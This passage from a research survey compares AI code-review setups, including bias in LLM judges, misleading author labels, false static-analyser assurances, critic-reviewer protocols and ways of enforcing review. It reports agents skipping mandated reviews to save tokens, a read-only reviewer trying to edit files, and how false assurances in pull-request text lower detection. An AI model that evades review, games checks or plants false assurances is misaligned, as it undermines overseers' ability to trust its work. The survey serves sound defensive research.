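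A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo approved 53% of the human solutions but 72% of all correct Java functions, including the human ones, so it must have approved more than 72% of the correct model-written ones. The gap could arise because GPT-4-turbo is biased toward model-written code, because the human solutions used project code it couldn't see, or because models tend to solve the easier problems.

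### Telling a judge that it wrote the code

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested directly whether a claim about authorship affects a judge's choice between a correct and an incorrect answer to a programming task. They attached a note to whichever answer came first and showed each pair in both orders, so the note accompanied the correct answer half the time. One note stated that the judge's own model family had generated the answer. Others described the answer's tone, length or origin.

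The models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B, have about 3 billion and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer when the task was to write code.

| Note on the first answer | Chosen when correct | Chosen when incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 56% |
| Generated by the judge's own model family | 64% | 54% |
| Generated by a well-known model | 66% | 61% |
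| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 76% |
| A refined revision of the other answer | 87% | 83% |
| Written in a confident tone | 93% | 92% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30% | 28% |

The note claiming shared authorship made little difference, but the note claiming a confident tone made the judge choose the first answer more than nine times out of ten, whether or not it was correct. Even without a note, this judge could barely tell the two answers apart, so it had little evidence of its own to weigh against the notes. The authorship note also had small, mixed effects on Qwen3-4B, but that model gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time.

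*Bias in the Loop* also reports results for a larger GPT model, but they can't count as independent evidence. Within each task, the GPT model's overall accuracy is higher than Qwen3-4B's by the same amount in all 12 conditions, including the one without a note. The difference is 12.48 percentage points for writing code, 8.50 for repairing it and 19.03 for writing tests. Separate measurements of two models wouldn't differ by exactly the same amount every time.

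So there is little evidence of strong self-preference in judging code, and it comes from old or very small models. The notes were used to test only how a judge behaves when told that it wrote the code. A reviewer might favour code in a familiar style even without being told who wrote it.

### Missing one's own bugs

A reviewer that is impartial about authorship could still repeat the author's mistake. A model that takes "30 days" to mean 30 days from the purchase when it writes the code may well read the request the same way when it reviews the code. Hiding the author's identity could reduce favouritism but wouldn't correct the misreading. The bias coefficient doesn't separate the two effects, so GPT-4-turbo's 0.41 could come from leniency towards its own code, from repeated misreadings or from both.

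Shared mistakes matter because the share of all changes that are faulty and still get approved depends on how often the reviewer misses the faults that this particular author makes:

P(faulty and approved) = P(faulty) × P(missed, given faulty)

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the author's, and which misses two-thirds of the faults, approves 100 faulty changes. A reviewer that misses 90% because it shares the author's assumptions approves 135. A benchmark built from bugs in human-written code might give both reviewers the same score.

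An approved change can even be more likely to be faulty than an unreviewed one. If the reviewer that misses 90% of the faults also rejects 20% of the sound changes, 16.6% of the changes it approves are faulty, compared with 15% before the review.

Adding reviewers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If 15% of changes are faulty and two reviewers each independently miss two-thirds of the faults, both will approve four-ninths of the faulty changes, or 6.7% of all changes. If the second reviewer instead misses 90% of what the first one missed, both will approve faulty code in 9% of all changes. This matters for products such as GitHub's, where one company's agents can write a change and review it.

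### Same-model and different-model reviewers

These percentages are illustrative, and experiments have not yet shown how often a model misses its own mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and ran 900 review sessions with three models from two developers. When a strong, different model reviewed the work, its F1 score did not differ significantly from that of the same model reviewing in a fresh session. A lightweight, different model scored no higher than the same model.

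One review by each of two models found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the stronger model, so the advantage may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

Of the errors that at least one of the two models found, both found 41.2%. If this overlap and the 56.7% describe the same pair of reviews, each reviewer found about 40% of all the errors. Two independent reviewers who each found 40% would share only 25% of their findings and together catch 64% of the errors. Different models evidently miss many of the same errors, probably because some errors are hard for every model.

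Planted errors also need not come from an author agent's mistaken assumption, so they may not include the faults that a same-model reviewer is most likely to repeat. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) comes closer to including them by using the models' own drafts. It paired GPT-5.5, running in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 in every combination of author and reviewer, and recorded whether the code passed its tests before and after review. The reported percentages imply about 116 tasks.

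| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

If models were especially blind to their own bugs, a different reviewer should fix clearly more failing drafts. On Claude's failing drafts, GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three. On GPT-5.5's, GPT-5.5 fixed 21, so a second look by the same model can be useful. Claude fixed five more than that, but it was also the stronger programmer in this test. The choice of reviewer clearly mattered, but a difference in ability explains these results at least as well as a special blindness to one's own bugs. The results also measure repair, which requires more than noticing the fault.

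*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in its comparisons of code auditors. Its setups differ in model, sampling and how readily they flag code, so it doesn't attribute the differences between them to the choice of vendor. It also found recurring errors, which would fit a model repeating the same wrong answer, but its records don't include what the model claimed each time, so they can't show that the errors were the same.

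A better experiment would collect faulty changes that one model wrote by accident, then have that model and another of equal ability review them. It would also include sound changes, to check that the second reviewer wasn't just flagging more changes overall. Until someone runs this experiment, using a different model for review is a sensible precaution, but we don't know how much it helps.

### Author labels, task wording and earlier verdicts

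The effect of surrounding text is easier to test, because researchers can change it without touching the code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable to attack. Their main test used 435 vulnerable functions in C and C++, each paired with its repaired version. The team tried two variants of each of three cues, and each variant had a reassuring and an alarming form:

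- **Author.** The code came from a former member of Google's Project Zero security team or from a new junior developer. In the other variant, it came from a productive long-time contributor or from a newcomer with a rejected contribution.
- **Framing.** The prompt mentioned either the benefit of recognising safe code or the harm from missing vulnerable code. In the other variant, it asked the model either to verify that the code followed security guidelines or to find violations.
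- **Earlier verdict.** An automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. In the other variant, the code had passed or failed its security checks before merging.

The table shows the share of vulnerable functions each model flagged with the alarming form minus the share it flagged with the reassuring one, in percentage points. A negative number means the model flagged fewer with the alarming form.

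| Model | Author's security record | Author's contributions | Stated consequence | Stated task | Safe or vulnerable | Passed or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 13 | 21 | 36 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 18 | 46 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22 | 11 | 26 | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 26 | −9 | 22 |
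| GPT-5.2 | −4 | 1 | 21 | 11 | −9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 0 | 14 | 17 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Author labels strongly affected the open models but had little overall effect on the three commercial ones. Claude flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was labeled a junior developer, and 15 only when the author was labeled a security expert. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite biases canceling out. Random variation between runs could produce the same pattern, and Claude's overall difference was not statistically significant.

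The prompt's framing affected every model in the expected direction. Mentioning the benefit of recognising safe code reduced recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while mentioning the harm from missed vulnerabilities left it almost unchanged. Asking for violations raised recall by 16 points. A team's instructions to its reviewer can therefore affect detection as much as anything the code's author says.

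Among the three commercial models, Claude was the most affected by being told that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. An explicit "safe" verdict lowered its recall by 12 points compared with the neutral prompt, while a statement that the code had passed its checks lowered it by only 2. GPT-5.2, by contrast, flagged vulnerable code less often when the prompt said that an analysis had already found it vulnerable. These results matter for pull requests because, as Shahriar and colleagues point out, tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit include the author's description in the prompt. An author agent can easily write in that description that everything has passed.

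All three cues had a stronger effect on faults that require reasoning about how a program behaves than on faults with a recognisable pattern. Author labels made an average difference of 17 points for the first kind and 9 for the second. Models presumably rely more on outside hints when the code leaves them uncertain.

### Ability or readiness

The cues mostly changed how readily the models flagged code. Across the 48 combinations of model and cue variant in C and C++, each extra point of recall came with 0.994 extra points of false alarms on the repaired functions, and the two changes had a correlation of 0.965.

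The models' explanations support this reading. When the stated author was a security expert, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had called safe both without a label and with the junior developer's name. It identified the real vulnerability in only two of them and was clearly wrong about five, so the label changed the verdict more often than it helped the model identify the fault.

But the experiment had little chance of detecting a loss of ability. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and precision stayed between 49% and 55%, so the models were at best barely better than chance at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. At a recall of 70%, a precision of 55% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. Any cue that makes such a reviewer flag more code will raise recall and false alarms by similar amounts. The results show that the cues didn't give the models an ability they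 lacked, but not that a strong reviewer would keep its ability when given the same cues.

A change in readiness can be rational. If a project's newcomers write more faulty code, a reviewer that is unsure about a change could reasonably take the author into account. Shahriar and colleagues object that closer inspection of sound code should not produce more false alarms. That is true if the reviewer can tell by inspection whether the code is sound, but these models often couldn't. Still, an approval based on the author's reputation adds no independent evidence about the code.

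### False assurances from analysis tools

Some of the text around the code contains claims that the reviewer can check. One example is the output of a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it, which is often given to an AI reviewer as evidence. For *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) built an analyser that lists risky operations in C and C++ functions and the checks that protect them. They then had models judge vulnerable and repaired functions with different versions of the analyser's output.

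For vulnerable functions, the researchers wrote false assurances, which were notes stating that a missing check was present. In one, they wrote that line 12 ensured an index wasn't negative, although that line only returned an error code. For repaired functions, they wrote false alarms, stating that the check added by the repair was missing or didn't protect the operation. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so that any difference came from whether the claims were true and not from the presence of notes.

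| Model | Vulnerable functions caught, true notes | Same, false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | Same, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances significantly lowered detection for DeepSeek-chat. False alarms didn't lower accuracy for any of the four models, and significantly improved it for DeepSeek-chat and DeepSeek-flash. Apparently, the model looks for a check and finds it when told that it is missing, but has a reason to stop looking when told that it exists. DeepSeek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

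DeepSeek-chat could usually recognise a false assurance when told to check. In a separate test where it only had to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It was less likely to refute every false claim about a function when the claims were assurances, so proving that a check is absent may still be somewhat harder than finding one that is present.

To compare the two effects across models, Liu and Gao calculate how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

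A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. A is zero if the model follows both kinds of false note equally, and positive if it follows assurances more. A averaged +0.16 over seven further models, as Liu and Gao had predicted before running them. False assurances significantly reduced detection for four of the seven. The largest drops were 19 points, for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

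Liu and Gao argue that a general change in readiness, as Shahriar and colleagues describe, can't explain this asymmetry. A false assurance can also make a reviewer worse at telling faulty code from sound code, because it appears only where the code is faulty. For DeepSeek-chat, the figures in the table give a d′ of about 1.1 when all the notes are true, and about 0.8 when the vulnerable functions have false assurances and the repaired ones have true notes. These values are rough because the percentages come from somewhat different sets of functions. An author agent that sincerely reports having handled a case it missed creates a similar problem, because its claim is false exactly where the reviewer needs to look.

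The tests used single functions outside their projects, and none of the 11 model configurations came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The effect also varied between samples. False assurances made no real difference to Qwen-plus on the first set of functions but lowered its detection by 11 points on another.

Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. A test of that size could miss a moderate effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that misleading text sways every reviewer. Other researchers have deliberately misled AI reviewers with text around the code, so teams can't assume that their own reviewer would resist it.

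Telling the reviewer to be sceptical didn't reliably improve detection. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, DeepSeek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On a new set of functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant. Removing the assurances lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and a second call judged the function after seeing which claims the first had refuted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised DeepSeek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the claims were false, with no loss when they were true. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of model calls.

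## How adversarial review is arranged

Adversarial review goes further than Liu and Gao's split between checking claims and judging code. It assigns one agent to find faults in a change, or in another agent's review of it, and keeps that agent separate from the author. The table lists five arrangements, ordered from least to most separation.

| Arrangement | What the reviewing agents see | Who edits the code | What ends the loop |
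|---|---|---|---|
| The author agent rereads its work | The whole session, including the reasoning behind the code | The author agent | The author agent's own judgement, or a fixed number of passes |
| A fresh session of the same model | The code, usually with the request | The author agent, after reading the findings | Usually one review |
| A different model | The code, usually with the request | The author agent or, in some designs, the reviewer | Usually one review |
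| A reviewer and a critic | The request and the code; the critic also sees the review | The author agent, once the two agree | Immediate approval by both, or a limit on rounds |
| Specialised reviewers and an arbiter | The request and the code; the arbiter also sees every review | The author agent | The arbiter's acceptance, or a limit on rounds |

### The same model, in the same session or a new one

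An author agent can check its own work with little extra work because it already has the request and the code. But its session, the running conversation that the model reads each time it responds, also contains the reasoning behind any mistake. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models without special training in reasoning. On average, the models failed to fix 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could fix when the same errors appeared in someone else's.

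The obvious remedy is to start a new session and give it only the finished work. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1, all work | F1, code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one pass | The full history | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Same session, second pass | The full history and the first review | 21.7% | 31.9% |
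| Fresh session with the request | The original prompt and the work | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Fresh session without it | The work alone | 28.6% | 40.7% |

The fresh session that saw only the work did significantly better than a second pass in the same session, but not significantly better than a single pass. Song first claimed an advantage over both, then withdrew the broader claim. The fresh session scored 37% to the single pass's 26% in the first run, and 25% to 29% in the second. Song excluded the third single-pass run because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so they might not have been the model's own output.

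The same-session reviews were also in Korean, like the material, while the fresh sessions reviewed in English. The scoring program compared keywords with a Korean answer key, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. A team that wants a second look should probably take it in a fresh session, but these results don't show that one fresh review beats one reread. The models in *CR-Bench* did gain from a second pass in the same session, but they were revising a review of someone else's code.

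### A different model as reviewer

A different model may not share the author's mistakes, although the code experiments described earlier couldn't separate that benefit from a difference in ability. An experiment on mathematics shows a larger contrast. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. A separate call to the same model then reviewed each solution, and so did gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family.

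Gemini was too harsh on its own work, the opposite of self-preference. It rejected 85% of its wrong answers and 35% of its right ones, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well a reviewer tells right answers from wrong ones, of about 1.4 for Gemini and 2.2 for gpt-oss-20b. The outside reviewer was therefore better at telling them apart, as well as less likely to reject an answer.

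Its 18 mistaken rejections did little damage because Gemini ignored 15 of them when asked to revise. In the other three cases, Gemini changed a right answer to a wrong one. After revision, 58 answers were right with Gemini as the reviewer and 64 with gpt-oss-20b, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment used only one pair of models and did not involve code, so it gives a reason to test a reviewer from another family but does not prove that one will work better.

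Newer models still make many mistakes when reviewing code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations that coding agents had produced without review, and 1,090 correct implementations of the same requests. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

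The study scores each reviewer by Youden's J, the share of wrong code it rejects minus the share of correct code it rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that approves everything scores 0. None of the ten scored above 0.15, so switching reviewers mostly changed which kind of error was made. The result applies to the information reviewers had in this test, and more context or the ability to run code might raise their scores.

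Another risk is that a reviewer with permission to edit the code can break a working draft. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's passing drafts. In one inspected case, a reviewer replaced a correct invariant (a condition the program must keep true throughout) with one that made the code fail the hidden tests. Another reviewer treated a delicate boundary case as something to tidy up. A read-only reviewer can still give bad advice, but the author agent can reject it.

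The same study suggests that a review adds less when the author has already checked its work thoroughly. Claude spent an average of 86 seconds on a draft and GPT-5.5 spent 39, so Claude may already have fixed the errors that a reviewer could find by reading.

### Adversarial Review: a critic for the reviewer

Since a reviewer can both miss faults and invent them, some designs add an agent to check the review. CodeAgent (2024) is an early example. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, ICML 2026) describes it as a system in which several agents discuss a change while a "QA-Checker" keeps them on the original question. In Qiu and Gill's own protocol, a critic instead disputes the review's findings.

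The protocol has three roles. The main agent writes the code, the reviewer looks for faults in it, and the critic looks for faults in the review. They work as follows:

1. The main agent produces a version of the code, which nobody may edit during the review.
2. The reviewer reads the original request, word for word, and the code. It approves the code or lists its flaws.
3. The critic reads the same material and the review. It checks whether each reported flaw is real and whether the reviewer missed any.
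4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review. They continue until they agree, for at most five rounds.
5. The main agent edits the code to address the agreed review, and the process starts again on the new version.

The loop ends when the reviewer finds no flaws in its first review of a version and the critic agrees immediately. If they approve it only after arguing, the main agent has to produce another version. All three agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had separate roles and sessions.

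Qiu and Gill compared the protocol with simpler arrangements and with MARS, a 2025 system. MARS uses five agents: an author, three reviewers that examine the work independently, and a meta-reviewer that weighs their arguments.

| Method | Agents | LiveCodeBench, 105 problems | Hard problems solved (of 57) | SWE-PRBench, F1 | SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 | – | 71.6% |
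| Author rereads | 1 | 77% | 35 | – | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 | 0.495 | – |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review, revised prompts | 3 | – | – | 0.533 | – |

The most prominent result is that MARS scored 87% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, against 82% for the simpler methods. The paper's results table gives those figures, but one passage in the text puts MARS at 85% with 43 hard problems solved. The table is almost certainly right, because the same passage puts MARS five points above the simpler methods' 82% and three hard problems above the single reviewer's 39, which makes 87% and 42. The abstract of another ICML version of *Adversarial Review* also describes the baseline as having six agents instead of five.

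Adversarial Review solved five more of the 105 problems than MARS did. Even if it solved every problem that MARS solved, an exact test would give p = 0.06. Qiu and Gill report one result per method, without confidence intervals. The ten-problem lead over no review is harder to attribute to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the critic. The single-reviewer and two-reviewer methods allowed the main agent one edit, and MARS allowed two rounds. Adversarial Review allowed new versions until both agents approved one immediately. Qiu and Gill treat the single-reviewer method as their protocol without the critic, but it also lacks the repeated edits. A fair test of the critic would let a single reviewer request as many new versions as Adversarial Review allows.

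Even a clear win on LiveCodeBench would be little evidence of how well a reviewer handles pull requests. Contest problems are self-contained, so the reviewer doesn't have to consider callers in other files or unwritten conventions. The score also measures whether the final code works, not how many defects the reviewer found. The main agent might fix an unreported bug while rewriting the code, or mishandle one that the reviewer described accurately.

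### False consensus

SWE-PRBench, Kumar's benchmark, tests the reviews themselves by comparing them with human comments on pull requests. Adversarial Review scored lowest of the methods tested on it, and two of Qiu and Gill's case studies suggest why. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic accepted them all and added another speculative bug, and the judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

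In the other case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a fault, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer confidently rejected the criticism without citing any code. The critic gave in, and the final review omitted the fault. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to one another, caught the fault.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning that the agents agree without enough evidence. It is an especially misleading form of rubber-stamping because the record contains two approvals and even a discussion.

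Their remedy was a stricter form of structured disagreement. The critic originally had to choose between "agree" and "disagree", but the revised prompts give it three options, each with a rule for how the reviewer must respond:

- **Agree.** The reviewer keeps all its findings.
- **Disagree, with evidence.** The critic cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer revises or drops it.
- **Disagree, with a concern.** The critic doubts a finding but can't cite code against it. The reviewer must cite code that confirms the finding, or drop it and cite code that refutes it.

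With these prompts, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the five results. However, Qiu and Gill wrote the prompts after studying failures on the benchmark and then tested them on the same 100 pull requests, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the prompts to those cases. Measuring how much would require testing the prompts on new pull requests.

The new rules also leave gaps. The critic needs evidence to contradict a finding but not to agree with an approval, so a change can still pass if both agents miss its fault. The reviewer must now adopt any missed bug that the critic adds, which would have kept the real fault in the review in the second case but could also add speculation like that in the first.

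Qiu and Gill tested the original protocol on SWE-bench Verified by giving it to Claude Code as written instructions. The agent applied it first to a plan and then to the code, with at most two versions of each. It solved 376 of the 500 issues, compared with 358 without review and 363 with MARS. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as it did without review.

In one case, Adversarial Review fixed a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, which lost its settings for hidden axis labels whenever a user cleared a plot. The other two methods restored the settings afterwards and failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review first made the same mistake, but the critic redirected the work to the function that erased the settings, and the resulting patch passed. In another case, Adversarial Review failed because the reviewer asked about a use that the issue hadn't mentioned, and the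 critic didn't object that it was out of scope. The main agent added code for that use and failed the tests, while the agent without review passed them with a smaller patch.

### Specialised reviewers and an arbiter

MARS avoids false consensus between reviewers by having them work separately, and a meta-reviewer makes the decision. Each reviewer accepts or rejects the code, gives a confidence score and explains its reasons. The meta-reviewer is instructed to weigh the evidence rather than count votes. If it rejects the code, the author revises it and three new reviews begin, with a limit of two rounds.

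In MARS, all three reviewers have the same instructions. Other systems assign each reviewer different topics. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) uses one reviewer for defects, robustness and style, and another for maintainability, performance and extensibility. A supervisor merges their comments, removes repetition and unsupported claims, and can request up to three rounds of revision. The system produces only a review, so nobody edits the code.

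*Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, a developer's account of reviewing more than 500 pull requests in a project with 22 services, describes a more elaborate system. Each service has a reviewer told to "flag aggressively" and another agent told to defend the code. The defender marks each finding as valid, invalid or ambiguous, and must cite specific code to call it invalid. Ambiguous findings go to a person. In one case, the reviewer warned that a database query lacked the usual protection against exposing other customers' data. The defender traced seven files and found that the service itself filtered the data by customer.

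The same system can check whether a change should be made at all. For an estimated 5% to 15% of pull requests, such as those that touch several services, one agent argues for a simpler solution and another defends the complexity. A lead agent decides between them, because research cited in the account found that both sides in such debates tend to judge themselves the winner.

The account reports a false-alarm rate of about 7%, but the defenders decided which findings were false alarms. In a detailed sample, they dismissed 8 of 112 findings. People audit about a tenth of the dismissals each week, but these audits wouldn't reveal a false alarm that a defender had wrongly confirmed. All the agents use the same model, so the 7% mainly measures how often two agents disagree. The account gives no figure for missed defects.

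### What to share and what to withhold

A reviewer needs both the request and the code. The fresh sessions in Song's experiment scored lower when they saw the original request, but that is a poor reason to withhold it. The difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.057), and many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or contradictions that a reader could spot without the request.

The author agent's reasoning can anchor the reviewer, a term Shahriar and colleagues use for an earlier verdict's influence on a later one. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, six models reviewed patches by GPT-5.4 with different kinds of evidence. None achieved its best balance of catches and false rejections when given GPT-5.4's full record of its work.

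Practitioners differ in how they handle the reasoning behind the code. freeCodeCamp, a programming tutorial site, describes Claude Forge, an open-source system in which the reviewer sees the code but none of the work that led to it. *Your AI Builds the Code. Who Reviews It?* also hides the author's decisions, but its reviewer reads the justifications left in code comments. The prompt describes these as "probably ok" but instructs the reviewer to verify them. In its first run, that reviewer reported 102 findings, including a function that could be made to read files outside its folder. The developer fixed some of them the same day but doesn't report how many of the 102 were correct. By contrast, the system with 22 services appoints an agent to argue for the code.

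These reports are anecdotes. None compares the same reviewer with and without the author's reasoning, so they can't settle which design is best.

Withholding everything also deprives the reviewer of useful information. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, the author agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 pieces that the researchers had deliberately removed from patches. A reviewer that isn't told why a team stopped retrying payments may recommend restoring the retries. It is reasonable to share the request, the code, the project's rules and recorded decisions, and the results of any checks that the harness ran, but to withhold the author's private reasoning and its assurances that the work is complete. If the author has to explain something, the reviewer could write its findings first and then check the explanation against the code. That order is plausible but untested in these reports.

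### Evidence for a finding

An agent told to find fault can always produce a suspicion, so many designs require proof, such as a failing test, steps that reproduce the problem, or a path traced through the code from an input to the wrong result.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* includes an agent's patch that was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false for a certain database filter. The patch checked whether the value was in `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through. A reviewer can find this bug by reading the code, then prove it with a short test that passes in 1 and expects an error.

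*TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, requires every reported issue to include a runnable test, the command to run it and the failing output. If a trusted solution also fails the test, the auditor has to consider whether the task itself is ambiguous. In *PROBE* (2026), a working demonstration confirms a bug only if the faulty code is also reachable in practice. The validating agent can't reject a finding just because no demonstration could be built. It can confirm such a finding by reasoning alone, but only with low confidence. This keeps hard-to-reproduce faults that a strict demand for tests would lose.

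The tests need checking too. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a harness runs each new test on a clean copy of the original faulty code and can send the test back for correction. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* keeps a generated test only if it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code.

That rule works for missing behaviour but not for damage to existing behaviour. In the session example, a test that the worker renews a session with 30 seconds left would pass on the old code and fail after the switch to milliseconds, so the rule would discard the test that exposes the bug. A reviewer therefore needs tests of the requested behaviour that fail before the change and tests of existing behaviour that pass before it.

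Even a valid test can be weak evidence. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, 82% of the patches that failed a generated test were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed one were acceptable. That is about the same as the rate among all the patches in that set that changed any code, so a passing test gave the reviewer almost no information. These percentages seem to come from only about 20 patches, but they illustrate why a reviewer shouldn't approve a patch based on one passing test alone.

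Unchecked evidence mainly made the reviewers more likely to reject patches. With organised notes on what might be missing, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches in a small set but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. Given the official test results, it classified all 122 patches in another set correctly. But those tests also defined which patches counted as correct, so the reviewer had practically been given the answer. Producing such a decisive test is hard when no official one exists.

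Some faults never show up in a test run. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a related task, in which agents build environments for testing other agents. Automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and a reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed. The reviewer's most common objection was that an agent could earn the reward through a shortcut without doing the work, and the automatic checks had never tried those shortcuts. It isn't clear how many of the 638 deserved rejection, because there is no independent count of the reviewer's errors.

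### Enforcing the review

An author agent can skip a review that only its instructions require. According to freeCodeCamp, this often happens in Superpowers, a framework whose review step depends on written instructions, because the agent decides the review isn't worth the tokens. Qiu and Gill's instructions for SWE-bench Verified try to prevent this by listing excuses the agent must not accept, such as "This change is too small to review", but the same agent still decides whether to obey the instructions.

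Claude Forge moves the decision to an orchestrator, which doesn't start the next stage until the reviewer approves. The reviewer can write only to a feedback file, and after three unsuccessful rounds the matter goes to a person. But the orchestrator is itself a Claude Code session, so the safeguard still depends on a model following instructions. An ordinary program is safer for this job. On LiveCodeBench, Qiu and Gill used a Python script to call each agent in turn.

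The program must also check that a review took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) sets out the conditions for a system in which a model from another company comments on finished work. The reviewer must receive the complete input, finish within a time limit without crashing, and return a usable verdict. It must not be able to change the project, and the program must keep a record of every attempt.

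These conditions came partly from failures in OpenTerminalAgent, Xu's own product. An earlier version counted a review as complete even if the reviewer had received only 1% of the input, as long as it returned a clean-looking verdict. The ban on editing also had to be enforced. When the researchers asked a read-only Codex reviewer to change files, it tried in all five trials, and every attempt failed. Claude couldn't try because it had no tools for writing files.

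A missing review can also count as an approval by default. In Tanveer's mathematics study, the program treated empty or unreadable reviews as acceptances. A provider's usage limit initially cut off 29% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and 16% were still unreadable after Tanveer shortened the input. In a live project, the same default would let code changes through unreviewed, so the program should report a failure and either retry the review or call a person.

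Good records make such errors traceable. Xu and Chen found during a later study that their program accepted verdicts from reviewers that had crashed after writing them. The program hadn't recorded whether each reviewer exited normally, so they couldn't tell which of the 25 reviews collected so far were affected. They set all 25 aside and started again.

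## False alarms from reviewers told to find fault

Telling an agent to find faults gives it no new information about the code, so it may catch more faults only because it flags more of everything, including correct code. This is mostly what happened with the cues that Shahriar and colleagues tested. Neutral-sounding requests can have a similar effect.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, five models had to decide whether a short Python function met its written description, without running it. The tasks come from three collections of programming problems called HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. There are more than 700, each with a correct and a buggy version. The researchers compared three prompts:

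- **Direct.** Answer yes or no.
- **Explain.** Answer yes or no, then give a short reason.
- **Full.** Answer yes or no. If the answer is no, explain the fault in detail and correct the code.

None of these prompts tells the model to be harsh. The table shows the share of correct functions that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, explain | HumanEval, full | MBPP, direct | MBPP, explain | MBPP, full |
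|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% | 34% | 36% | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 75% | 92% | 88% |
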